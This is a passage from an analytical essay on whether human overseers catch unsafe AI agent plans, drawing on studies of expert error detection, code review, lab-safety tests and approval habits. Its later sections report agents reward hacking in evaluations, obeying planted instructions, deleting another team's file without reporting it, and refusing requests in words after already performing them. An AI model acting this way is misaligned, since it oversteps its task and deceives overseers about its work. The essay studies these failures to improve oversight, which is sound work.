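The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose an overseer reads 40 plans a day for 225 days a year, and one plan in 1,000 is unsafe. Of the 9,000 plans she reads in a year, nine are unsafe. If she detects 60% of unsafe plans and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, she stops five or six of the nine, along with about 450 safe plans. The agent revises every plan she stops, so she rarely finds out whether the original would have done any harm. The three or four unsafe plans she approves may cause damage months later in another department, where nobody connects it with the plan. These plans look like successes to her, so each mistake can make her more confident,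 much as in the typhoid ward.

A reviewer gets much better feedback on some kinds of plan than on others. If an agent's change to a website crashes it, the reviewer will know within minutes. We should therefore expect reviewers to get better at recognising plans that fail, but not necessarily plans that succeed and cause harm.

An overseer could learn to notice errors by doing other work where mistakes come to light quickly. A hospital could also give overseers the feedback they lack by deliberately planting faults in plans. But if expertise is usually fractionated, meaning that people are skilled at some parts of a job and not others, someone who is good at a job may not be good at finding errors in it.

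### Experts and novices searching for errors

Experiments can test this more directly than interviews because the researchers know where the errors are. In *Cross-modal music integration in expert memory*, Drai-Zerbib and Baccino (2018) played short classical melodies to 53 musicians from the conservatoire in Nice and showed them scores, each with one note that differed from the recording. The musicians had to find and name that note within a time limit. The 26 experts, who had more than 12 years of training, had an error rate of 21%, compared with 46% for the 27 non-experts, who had five to eight years.

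Some of the altered notes belonged to the key of the piece and others did not. The musicians read some scores while listening and others only afterwards, relying on their memory of the music. The table shows how often they failed in each case.

| When they read the score | Altered note | Experts' error rate | Non-experts' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| While listening | Within the key | 8% | 27% |
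| While listening | Breaks the key | 9% | 37% |
| After listening | Within the key | 46% | 64% |
| After listening | Breaks the key | 22% | 56% |

Overall, the experts made fewer errors when the altered note broke the key (16%) than when it didn't (27%), while for the non-experts it made no real difference. The experts could evidently use the rules of harmony to find a suspicious note. When they had to rely on memory, they failed on nearly half of the altered notes that stayed in key.

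This is good evidence that expertise can help people find errors, but the study has two limitations. The experts were on average 34 years old and the non-experts 15, although Drai-Zerbib and Baccino found no effect of age on how long people looked at the notes. More importantly for oversight, every score contained an altered note, so nobody could raise a false alarm about a correct score.

In *Don't overthink it*, Boutin, Davis and colleagues (2022) used a task closer to reviewing a plan. Fifteen business analysts and 15 novices looked at 75 business process models, which are flowcharts of how an organisation does something, such as taking a fast-food order. A third of the models were correct, a third misused the symbols or arrows, and a third had errors of meaning, such as steps in the wrong order (as in fault B). Participants had to find each error and say what type it was.

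The analysts were not significantly more accurate than the novices. If anything, they did worse on the correct models, where they tended to report errors that didn't exist, though this difference narrowly missed significance. An overseer with this tendency would be like the more suspicious of the invented overseers described earlier.

However, Boutin and colleagues required only one project and 15 hours of work on such models for an analyst to qualify as an expert. They also chose processes that everyone knew and taught everyone the notation before the test, which removed much of the advantage an expert might have had. We can therefore infer little from their result about an administrator with 20 years' experience of databases, but it does suggest that a job title and a little practice are not enough.

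*Error Recovery in the Wilderness of ICU* (Patel, Shine and Almoosa, 2014) summarises experiments in which researchers planted errors in written clinical cases and asked doctors to find them. Physicians working alone found fewer than half of the errors. Experts were better at detecting errors that required combining several facts about the patient, as the experienced nurse did with the baby's skin, temperature and bleeding. The errors that residents (doctors still in training) detected were more often procedural. Patel and colleagues relate this difference to the doctors' everyday work, in which experts make the high-level decisions and residents look after patients from day to day. So if a hospital always has its most senior person review plans, routine steps might get less attention.

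Highly specific experience seems to matter a great deal. *Analysis of errors made on in utero MR studies* examines real reports on brain scans of unborn babies. One radiologist, who had already read more than 1,000 such scans, made errors in 3.8% of reports, compared with 11.0% for the other radiologists. This is only one person, who may have been unusually good to begin with. But a hospital that asked only for "a radiologist" would have overlooked a nearly threefold difference in error rates.

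### What experts miss

Experts at a search can still miss things they aren't searching for. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for small lumps called nodules in CT scans of lungs. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. Expertise still helped somewhat, since four radiologists saw the gorilla and nobody in a group of untrained people did.

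People can miss something in plain view when their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. This matters for oversight because overseers usually read with a particular danger in mind. A person checking that an agent won't delete anything important may read a line about laboratory results without noticing what is wrong with it.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The 30% figure can't be applied directly to overseers, because reading a plan is a different task from scanning a picture and the volunteers were not professional screeners. But the result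 is a reason to be cautious about the experiments on music and flowcharts, in which most or all of the items contained an error. An expert who does well in such a test might do considerably worse when 999 of every 1,000 plans they review are safe.

People have had trouble reviewing machines' recommendations in particular. Klein and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline pilots in a simulator had to accept or reject an automated system's proposals. Even though they were working in their own field, the pilots often didn't notice when a proposal conflicted with safe operation, because they could not anticipate how it would affect the aircraft's later configuration. An overseer reading the hospital plan faces the same difficulty whenever the harm lies several steps beyond the line she is reading.

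### Does supervising agents teach people to supervise them?

If people get poor feedback when they review plans, they may not improve much with practice. The best evidence so far comes from programmers, because many of them have been working with agents. Many also review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents during seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. When they divided the reviews into tenths by experience, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Requests for changes fell by half, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers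 did not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers looked less carefully after seeing many harmless changes. They point out that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer with no objections has little to write. Approvals and comments would therefore tend to move in opposite directions even if everyone read as carefully as before.

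The reviewers may have been right to approve more pull requests. The companies behind the main agents updated them during 2025, so the code may have improved, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it did. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and that later pull requests were no smaller than earlier ones. But experience and date are hard to separate, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. Approvals could have risen because reviewers raised fewer false alarms, missed more bad code, or had less bad code to find. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to establish which changes were faulty.

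Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more encouraging interpretation of similar behaviour. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking every action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something needs correcting.

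This is plausible, and it would count against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. It doesn't show that they intervene at the right moments. A new user who disapproves of an action can refuse it when the agent asks, while a user who has switched on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent. Interruptions could therefore become more frequent without any improvement in judgement. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

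Anthropic had Claude classify users' reasons for interrupting the agent, because privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the conversations. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The common reasons don't include a separate category for preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

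*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study from Stanford, analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. The developers interrupted the agent in only 4.5% of turns, but in another 45.7% they pushed back afterwards by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

Developers were less selective, however, in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the code, keeping 65% of its lines compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Yet an automated scanner found that the code from the agent-written sessions introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as the shared code. Baumann and colleagues caution that developers may have kept more lines because the code suited their needs better, or because they examined it less. A program with a security hole usually runs normally,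 so a developer who waits for something to break would probably miss the hole, though a security reviewer might find it.

This fits the expectation that people learn from failures they can see. But the Stanford figures don't compare beginners with experienced users, and none of these studies measured how often people detected unsafe plans. Practice with agents clearly changes how people supervise them. It is still unknown whether it makes them better at recognising danger, and the quality of the feedback gives little reason to assume it does.

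### The laboratory results in step 2

In Fault A, the agent would merge results from two laboratories that use different units. Suppose the overseer's only relevant experience is reviewing agents' plans, and she has approved dozens of merges. If some of those also mixed up units, the software would probably have raised no error and the agent would have reported success. Perhaps a doctor puzzled over a strange number weeks later, but nobody told the overseer, so she still thinks merging tables is safe.

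A laboratory scientist has probably had better feedback. When a result from another hospital looks impossible, she can call and learn the same day that its laboratory uses different units. After a few such calls, she would expect any plan for merging results to include a unit conversion, so she might notice that this one doesn't, as the naval commander noticed the missing messages. A database administrator could read the same line and see only two tables with matching columns, as the trainee nurse saw only a baby who needed warming.

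The scientist could still miss the mixed units, particularly if her task was only to check that no results would be lost. She would have a better chance if she could see several of the merged readings, since a single one would give her nothing to compare it with. A healthy blood glucose reading is about 5 in millimoles per litre and about 90 in milligrams per decilitre, so a column containing both would look obviously wrong to her.

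## What knowledge of risk adds to knowledge of the field

Risk knowledge means knowing how work in a field causes harm, by accident or attack, and what prevents it. The laboratory scientist who expects a unit conversion has some of it, because she has learned something about how her work goes wrong. Many people who know their field well and are good at their jobs lack this knowledge for at least some of the dangers involved.

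### Why good workers can lack it

Risk knowledge covers several abilities, and a person may have some without the others:

- knowing the hazards of the work and the safeguards against them
- imagining how somebody could misuse a system on purpose
- knowing the rules, such as laws, safety standards and the employer's own procedures

A reviewer also needs to have safety in mind while reading, which is a matter of attention more than knowledge.

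People can do a job well for years without the first two abilities because ordinary work seldom requires them. Suppose one backup in 100 is unreadable, and an administrator moves five databases a year, deleting each old one without testing its backup. After ten years and 50 moves, there is about a 60% chance that every backup was sound. Even if one was unreadable, she would find out only if somebody needed it. Her record would show no failures, and she might teach her method to trainees.

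Misuse is also easy to overlook, because most users are trying to use a system properly. If a form for booking holidays accepts a negative number of days, nobody will notice until an employee tries it. Rules are easier to learn, since an employer can teach them in an afternoon. They contain what other people learned from accidents, though often without the reasons.

### Two flaws in 160 lines of code

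Software is a good field for testing these abilities separately, because researchers can plant a flaw in a program and see who finds it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review a proposed change to a program online. Of these, 71% had at least three years' professional experience. The 160-line change let users register for a web service. The researchers told everyone to assume that it ran and passed its tests.

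The program had two security flaws. If a certain database error occurred, it would write the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break quickly.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first group received no special instruction. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction plus a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 security questions, and the other's had only seven, all relevant to the code.

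| Group | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Braz and colleagues report that the instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is an odds ratio. Their counts imply that 8 of the 33 uninstructed reviewers found at least one of the two flaws (odds of 8 to 25, or 0.32), compared with 84 of the 117 reviewers in the other three groups (odds of 84 to 33, or about 2.5). The probability of success therefore rose only threefold, from 24% to 72%, which is still a large effect for such a short instruction.

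The checklists made no significant difference beyond that, although groups of about 40 people are too small to rule out a modest benefit. A few people said they read the checklist only after finishing their review or didn't consider it at all. Others read it but lacked the knowledge to use it. A checklist can remind a reviewer to check whether a program scrambles passwords securely, but the reviewer still has to know that the MD5 algorithm is weak or look it up. Some looked it up. One reviewer who missed the flaw explained, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable".

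Neither years as a professional developer nor years with the programming language significantly predicted who found either flaw. The study was too small to rule out an effect, but this result is what we would expect if people can program for years without learning about such hazards. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password had learned about the hazard from their employer, a bank that emailed staff warnings about sensitive information in logs.

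People who said they actively considered security when writing code were more likely to find the logged password. However, the researchers asked about this after revealing the flaws, so finding the password may have improved people's opinion of their own habits.

As in the experiment with musicians, everyone reviewed flawed material, so we can't tell how often the instruction would lead people to object to safe code.

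### A familiar attack and an unfamiliar one

An instruction can make people look for danger without teaching them to recognize it. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), separates these two problems more clearly. Its experiment gave 146 people, most of them software practitioners, code for managing employees' holidays. The code came in two versions, both of which failed to check what users entered.

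The version that 80 people reviewed was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. This attack is described in textbooks and appears in a popular web comic. The other 66 people reviewed a version that accepted negative numbers, which users could enter to benefit themselves. Both flaws had the same cause and were simple to fix.

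Before anyone mentioned security, 52 of the 80 people whose code contained the familiar flaw, an SQL injection, found it, compared with 14 of the 66 whose code contained the unfamiliar one, a problem with negative numbers. The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of those, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the problem with negative numbers.

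Someone who finds a flaw as soon as she is told to look for danger probably knew enough to recognise it but had been paying attention to something else. We can therefore use both experiments to estimate how many failures came from misdirected attention. For the two flaws from 2022, the table compares the uninstructed group with the group given only the instruction.

| Flaw | Missed without a prompt | Missed with a prompt | Share of misses the prompt removed |
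|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 35% | 19% | 46% |
| Logged password | 97% | 54% | 45% |
| Use of MD5 | 79% | 39% | 50% |
| Negative numbers | 79% | 68% | 13% |

Misdirected attention seems to explain about half of the failures for three of the flaws, but only about an eighth for the flaw involving negative numbers. These are rough estimates. In the 2021 experiment, participants got a second chance to read the code along with the warning, and the second reading may have helped by itself.

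Missing knowledge probably explains much of the rest, but not all of it. The people who never found the negative numbers cited a lack of attention ten times and a lack of knowledge or experience six times. Eight said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability. But people may misjudge why they missed something. Someone who has never thought about what a negative number could do might well remember the failure as carelessness.

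The two problems need different remedies. A manager can redirect a reviewer's attention with a one-sentence instruction, although nobody in these experiments had to stay alert through 40 plans a day. An overseer whose whole job is to look for danger already has that instruction, so her remaining mistakes are more likely to come from fatigue or from hazards she doesn't know about. Just hearing about accidents may not help much, and one survey links awareness of incidents involving agents to laxer approval.

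### Hazards in the laboratory

Laboratory workers have to worry about accidents more than attackers. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on laboratory safety with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. In the scenarios, a model has to list the hazards or predict the consequences of a particular unsafe action.

Many of the multiple-choice questions cover things a scientist could go years without needing to know. For example, some solvents, notably ethers, can form explosive peroxides after exposure to air. Anyone who finds peroxide crystals in a container should leave it where it is and call the safety staff, because moving it could make it explode. A chemist who uses up her solvents quickly might never see such crystals.

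Zhou and colleagues also gave a sample of the multiple-choice questions to 50 people with laboratory experience, who answered 25 questions each. They averaged 65.5%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The best scored 83%, roughly the same as GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study.

This suggests that people can work in a laboratory without knowing much about its hazards, but the evidence is limited. All but two of the participants were students, and none could consult reference materials, which they could do before a real experiment. Zhou and colleagues think experts with references could score nearly 100%, though they did not test this. Some of the official answers are also debatable. One question asks why it is crucial not to distil a solvent to dryness. The official answer is that residues may decompose into hazardous by-products, so a chemist who worried more about explosive residues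 would be marked wrong.

Choosing the right answer from a list is also easier than noticing a hazard without help. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, but none of the models, which dated from around 2024, scored above 70% at identifying hazards in the scenarios. People did not take the scenario test.

A newer study, *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026), tested people and models on both kinds of task. It used pictures from a robot's cameras in a laboratory to create 164 tasks. In one part, people and models answered multiple-choice questions. In the other, they had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and plan what to do. People scored 92.0 on the first part and 87.3 on the second, while GPT-5.2 scored 76.4 and 53.7.

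A model's knowledge of the right answer was therefore a much worse guide to whether it could spot hazards than a person's was. A written exam might be a reasonable first screen for human overseers, although group averages don't show whether the same people did well on both parts.

### A licence to use an AI scientist

Some researchers want to make such an exam compulsory. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, discuss agents that plan experiments and carry them out with laboratory equipment. They argue that an agent could follow all the correct steps of a chemical synthesis and still produce a toxic gas, which a human expert could often foresee. They therefore propose that people should need a licence to use these agents, as drivers do. To get one, users would have to complete training and pass a test on responsible use. Committees with expertise in AI safety would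 assess the risks of the research itself, rather than rely on researchers to disclose them.

*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of this article, proposed recording every session under the user's licence number and possibly revoking the licence for irresponsible use. The less strict published version recommends monitoring serious incidents and anonymised patterns of use, to protect privacy and intellectual property. This is easier for laboratories to accept, but it would make it harder to identify licence holders who keep missing dangers.

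Tang and colleagues make a reasonable case for training, but they offer no evidence that a licence would improve detection. People could pass a licensing test that mostly covered rules and still have the problem that the checklist users had with MD5. A better test would ask candidates to review a mix of safe plans and plans with planted hazards, and would count their false alarms.

### The deletion in step 4

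In fault B, the agent would delete the old database before testing a restore. An administrator might know how to do both steps well and see nothing unusual in either. To catch the fault, she needs to know that a backup can fail without anyone noticing, and that leaving irreversible steps until last is a good safeguard.

If she knows this but is busy working out whether the new database is large enough, an instruction to look for possible data loss might be all she needs. A checklist could mislead her. If one item were "The plan includes a restore test", she could truthfully tick "yes" even if the test came after the deletion. The item would have to specify that the test comes before the deletion, and whoever wrote it would have to understand the hazard.

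A person used to imagining misuse might also ask where the agent will store the backup in step 4 and who will be able to read it. The backup contains every patient's records, so it would be as useful to a thief as the original.

### A safety specialist who doesn't know the field

The hospital could instead give the plan to someone who has spent 20 years investigating industrial accidents but knows nothing about databases. She would probably catch fault B, because leaving irreversible steps until last is good advice in most industries. But agents delete temporary files all the time, and she might not know which deletions are harmless. If she stopped every plan that deleted something, she would catch the dangerous ones but also raise many false alarms. She would probably miss fault A, the mixed laboratory units, because merging two tables doesn't sound dangerous.

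There is little direct evidence about risk specialists who don't know the field. Both experiments on code review tested only people who could read code. While preparing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues asked two security engineers to review the code, and each found both flaws, but these engineers understood software as well as security. Tang and colleagues say that people who test scientific agents by attacking them need to know both the field and its risks, but they don't test the claim.

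Some results from language models point in the same direction, though people may behave differently. In the hazard identification test, GPT-4o-mini beat the larger GPT-4o partly because it listed more hazards, which gave it more chances to match the official answers. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list the same number, GPT-4o scored higher. A safety specialist who objects to everything could seem skilled for the same reason, if nobody counts her false alarms. Zhou and colleagues also found that most models did worse when given extra safety reference material. They suspect that this general information distracted the models from the details that mattered.

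Reading those details takes training in the field. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs, measurements and other records from real laboratories to test whether people and AI models can work out what is happening in an experiment, what might have caused it or what to do next. On 100 questions about organic chemistry, five undergraduates averaged 31.0% and five participants at PhD level averaged 45.9%, slightly ahead of the best model's 43.7%. The groups were tiny, and only some of the questions concern risks. But a person who doesn't understand what is happening in a flask will often be unable to judge whether it is dangerous.

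The accident investigator could partly make up for this by asking a database administrator about every deletion. She would find it harder to ask about the laboratory results, because she would have no reason to suspect them.

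## Knowing how AI agents themselves go wrong

An experienced supervisor reviewing a colleague's plan knows that beginners forget to test backups and that tired people skip steps, so she checks for both. Knowledge of the agent is the equivalent understanding of how AI agents in general, and this one in particular, tend to fail. It seems the most likely kind of knowledge to reveal fault C in the hospital plan, where the agent may "adjust" the validation script until its checks pass.

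### Failures that a colleague would rarely produce

Agents sometimes cheat by reaching a goal through a shortcut the task doesn't allow, which researchers also call reward hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them break into simulated computer systems within set rules. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked for cheating sometimes tried to cheat. In one test, which was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. It did no damage, but a human tester would probably just have reported that the test was broken.

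An agent may also obey instructions that somebody has planted in a document. If a CV contained a note telling the reader to rank this candidate first, a recruiter would probably reject the candidate, but an agent might do what the note says.

Agents also exceed their tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

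Users seem to complain most about agents overstepping. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. It classes 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 6% as reward hacking, with some reports in more than one class. A language model classified the reports, which are unverified. Users can report only what they notice, and they would notice a missing folder sooner than a test the agent had made easier to pass, so reward hacking may be more common than these figures suggest.

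Employees also cut corners, fall for fraudulent emails and overstep their authority, and good managers watch for it. But a manager can usually infer one quality in a person from another. Someone skilled enough to write the hospital plan would almost certainly know that loosening a check defeats its purpose. An overseer can't safely make this inference about an agent, because AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less.

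### The right number from the wrong fly

An overseer can judge the product an agent delivers or the process that produced it. In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, specialists learned that a good product can come from a bad process.

In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to analyse how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its results fell within the limits the team had set for a correct answer, so the team initially thought it had succeeded.

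When the researchers reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a faster or slower fly, the same method would have produced a wrong answer in an equally tidy output file.

Ryo also showed Passi and Singh a quick way to check an agent's work partway through. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. Someone who knew a lot about agents but nothing about flies would not have thought of this check.

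The check doesn't catch every error. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame of the video, but the legs still alternate and the program runs without errors. Human programmers make this mistake too, so an experienced one would know to look for it. Catching some of an agent's failures therefore takes ordinary knowledge of the field, applied to how the agent did the work as well as to the result.

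Other lessons were specific to agents. The team debated how much of the method to include in the agent's instructions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that very detailed instructions could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that success would be weak evidence of how the agent would do for other scientists. Sparse instructions made the agent's own assumptions easier to see. Ryo expected them to make the agent explore and write more, but it wrote less and did slightly worse than with detailed instructions. The team also distinguished between an agent that succeeds once and one that succeeds repeatedly, with the same instructions or with different wording.

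These specialists knew their field well and still had to learn such things by trial. But Passi and Singh describe a few episodes in one laboratory, where people were deliberately looking for failures. Their study doesn't measure how many failures the team missed, or whether it got better at finding them.

### Asking the agent what it did

Agents don't describe their process reliably, which makes it much harder to judge. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that models wrote while working wasn't a dependable guide either. They often didn't mention the cheating in it, and in other cases they considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

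Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, another test of agents, found that the agents' written reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. Reading the reasoning is therefore worthwhile, but an overseer can't treat the absence of such a rationale as evidence of honest work.

An agent's words can even contradict its actions. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for retrieving sensitive records, then asked them to do things they were not allowed to do. Sometimes a model refused a request in its final reply after already using a tool to carry it out. This happened 219 times even when the models had instructions to check first that an action was authorised. Someone who read only the replies would have thought the models had behaved well, so an overseer needs to know that the log of actions is better evidence of what an agent did than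 the agent's own summary.

### What 303 people noticed

If people need to understand agents to supervise them, we would expect experts in other subjects to often miss an agent's failures. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with HAT-Lab, a platform that imitates everyday work with agents. The researchers recruited 303 people online and gave each three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering emails or preparing a medical report. In every task, the agent had been tampered with so that it would mislead or harm its user. The researchers told people to concentrate on the task, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

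Each person saw one of three warnings. The weakest was a notice at the start, the next was a small reminder beside every answer, and the strongest was an alert that interrupted the user when the agent produced something suspicious. The table shows how often people noticed something.

| Warning | IT professionals | General users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 6.8% | 9.6% | 8.6% |
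| Reminder beside every answer | 18.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupts | 22.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% |

With the weakest warning, people noticed something only 8.6% of the time and could correctly say what was wrong 2.7% of the time. The strongest warning roughly tripled the rate of noticing, but people still noticed nothing in three-quarters of cases. It helped most where they could easily check the agent's work. Noticing rose from 6% to 40% for the cover letters, but only from 8% to 15% for the travel bookings. The researchers say they randomly assigned about 100 people to each warning, but their results tables show groups of 183, 60 and 60, which makes the comparison between warnings harder to trust.

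#### Were the professionals really worse?

Li and colleagues call the lower figures for IT professionals the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts use their knowledge to judge what an agent produces and then trust how it works. This is plausible and resembles what nearly happened with the fruit flies, but they don't report a test of the gap between the two groups. The p-value they quote beside this claim is for a different finding, that people who noticed an attack had trusted AI less at the start than people who did not.

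The percentages in the table appear to count tasks rather than people. With the weakest warning, 69 professionals did three tasks each and noticed something in about 14 of 207, while 114 general users noticed something in about 33 of 342. If the two groups were equally observant, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The professionals also did worse with the other two warnings, but those groups included only 29 and 21 professionals, and combining the results for all three warnings doesn't make the gap more convincing.

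The gaps on the two programming tasks look more dramatic, but a few different answers could have removed one of them. On that task, the professionals never noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of general users, which would be three people out of 37.

We therefore can't conclude that expertise makes people worse at noticing a compromised agent, but the figures make it unlikely that the IT professionals were much better than everyone else. That may be unsurprising, since several tasks had nothing to do with IT. Li and colleagues say it remains an open question whether doctors or recruiters would show the same pattern in their own work.

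#### A sceptical habit

Li and colleagues also describe a "security mindset", a habit of questioning what the agent does. People who reported relying on their own judgement noticed something in 19.6% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the whole sample. The whole sample includes these people, so the figure for everyone else works out at about 11%.

This is a sizeable difference, but the causation may partly run the other way, because the researchers asked people after each task what they had relied on. Someone who had just spotted a strange sentence in a cover letter would have good reason to say that she had used her own judgement. People who said before the experiment that they often double-checked AI did no better than those who said they rarely double-checked it.

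Knowing that AI can fail may have helped a little. With the weakest warning, people who had heard of or experienced problems with AI, or weren't sure whether they had, noticed something in 9.5% of tasks, compared with 5.0% for those who had not. The difference was statistically significant. Frequent users of AI did no better than occasional ones. This fits the idea that people learn about agents from seeing them fail, and not just from using them, although 9.5% is still very low.

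The experiment has two other limits. Its participants were focused on finishing a task, whereas an overseer told to look for danger would probably notice more, as the code reviewers with a security instruction did. Every task also involved a compromised agent, so we don't know how often sceptical people would raise a false alarm about an honest one.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

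Programmers who use agents every day can review the code an agent writes, but the agent also asks them for permission to act along the way, such as by running a command or reading a file. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the finished code.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they review an agent's code and approve its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing an agent's code carefully evidently doesn't make developers equally careful about approving its actions.

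Developers who read diffs, which show what changed between two versions of a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action in the survey without careful checking, including destructive commands.

Knowing what can go wrong wasn't associated with more caution. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

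Heavier use could explain this. People who work with agents all day hear about more incidents and also face more requests for approval, which they may stop reading. When Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited, the odds ratio fell only slightly, from 3.0 to 2.8. But their measures of use are crude, since one daily user might face 5 requests and another 500.

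Carelessness could also be the cause, since developers who approve actions carelessly may have more incidents of their own to know about. Only 46 developers reported knowing of no incident. The survey therefore doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless, but it gives no reason to think that this knowledge is enough to make them careful.

All these answers are self-reported. Approving an action without close review also isn't always a mistake. A developer who has confined the agent to a copy of the project, for example, can reasonably let it delete files there. But Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom compensated with more safeguards. Only 20% of the whole sample said they logged or audited what their agents did.

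### Every model is a different colleague

An overseer who has learned how one agent fails may know little about how another fails. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. The table shows some of the results, including several that Faisal reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
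|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In 1,000 such runs, we would expect GPT-6.2 Astra to cheat about 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. The company that made a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats, because the rates for Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Experience with an earlier version is also a poor guide, since the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 is less than a third of that for Claude Opus 5. Small differences between models mean little, because the estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%.

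The ranking also depends on the type of failure. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting planted text, although several other models cheated less. An overseer who had read only that a model rarely cheats might watch for the wrong kind of failure. AISI also found that models cheat in different ways. Some search the internet for the answer, while others attack a system they were supposed to leave alone.

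This knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Gray Swan's site lists reports on five new models dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. If a hospital's supplier switches to a newer model, the overseer may be supervising an agent with different tendencies, even though its plans look the same.

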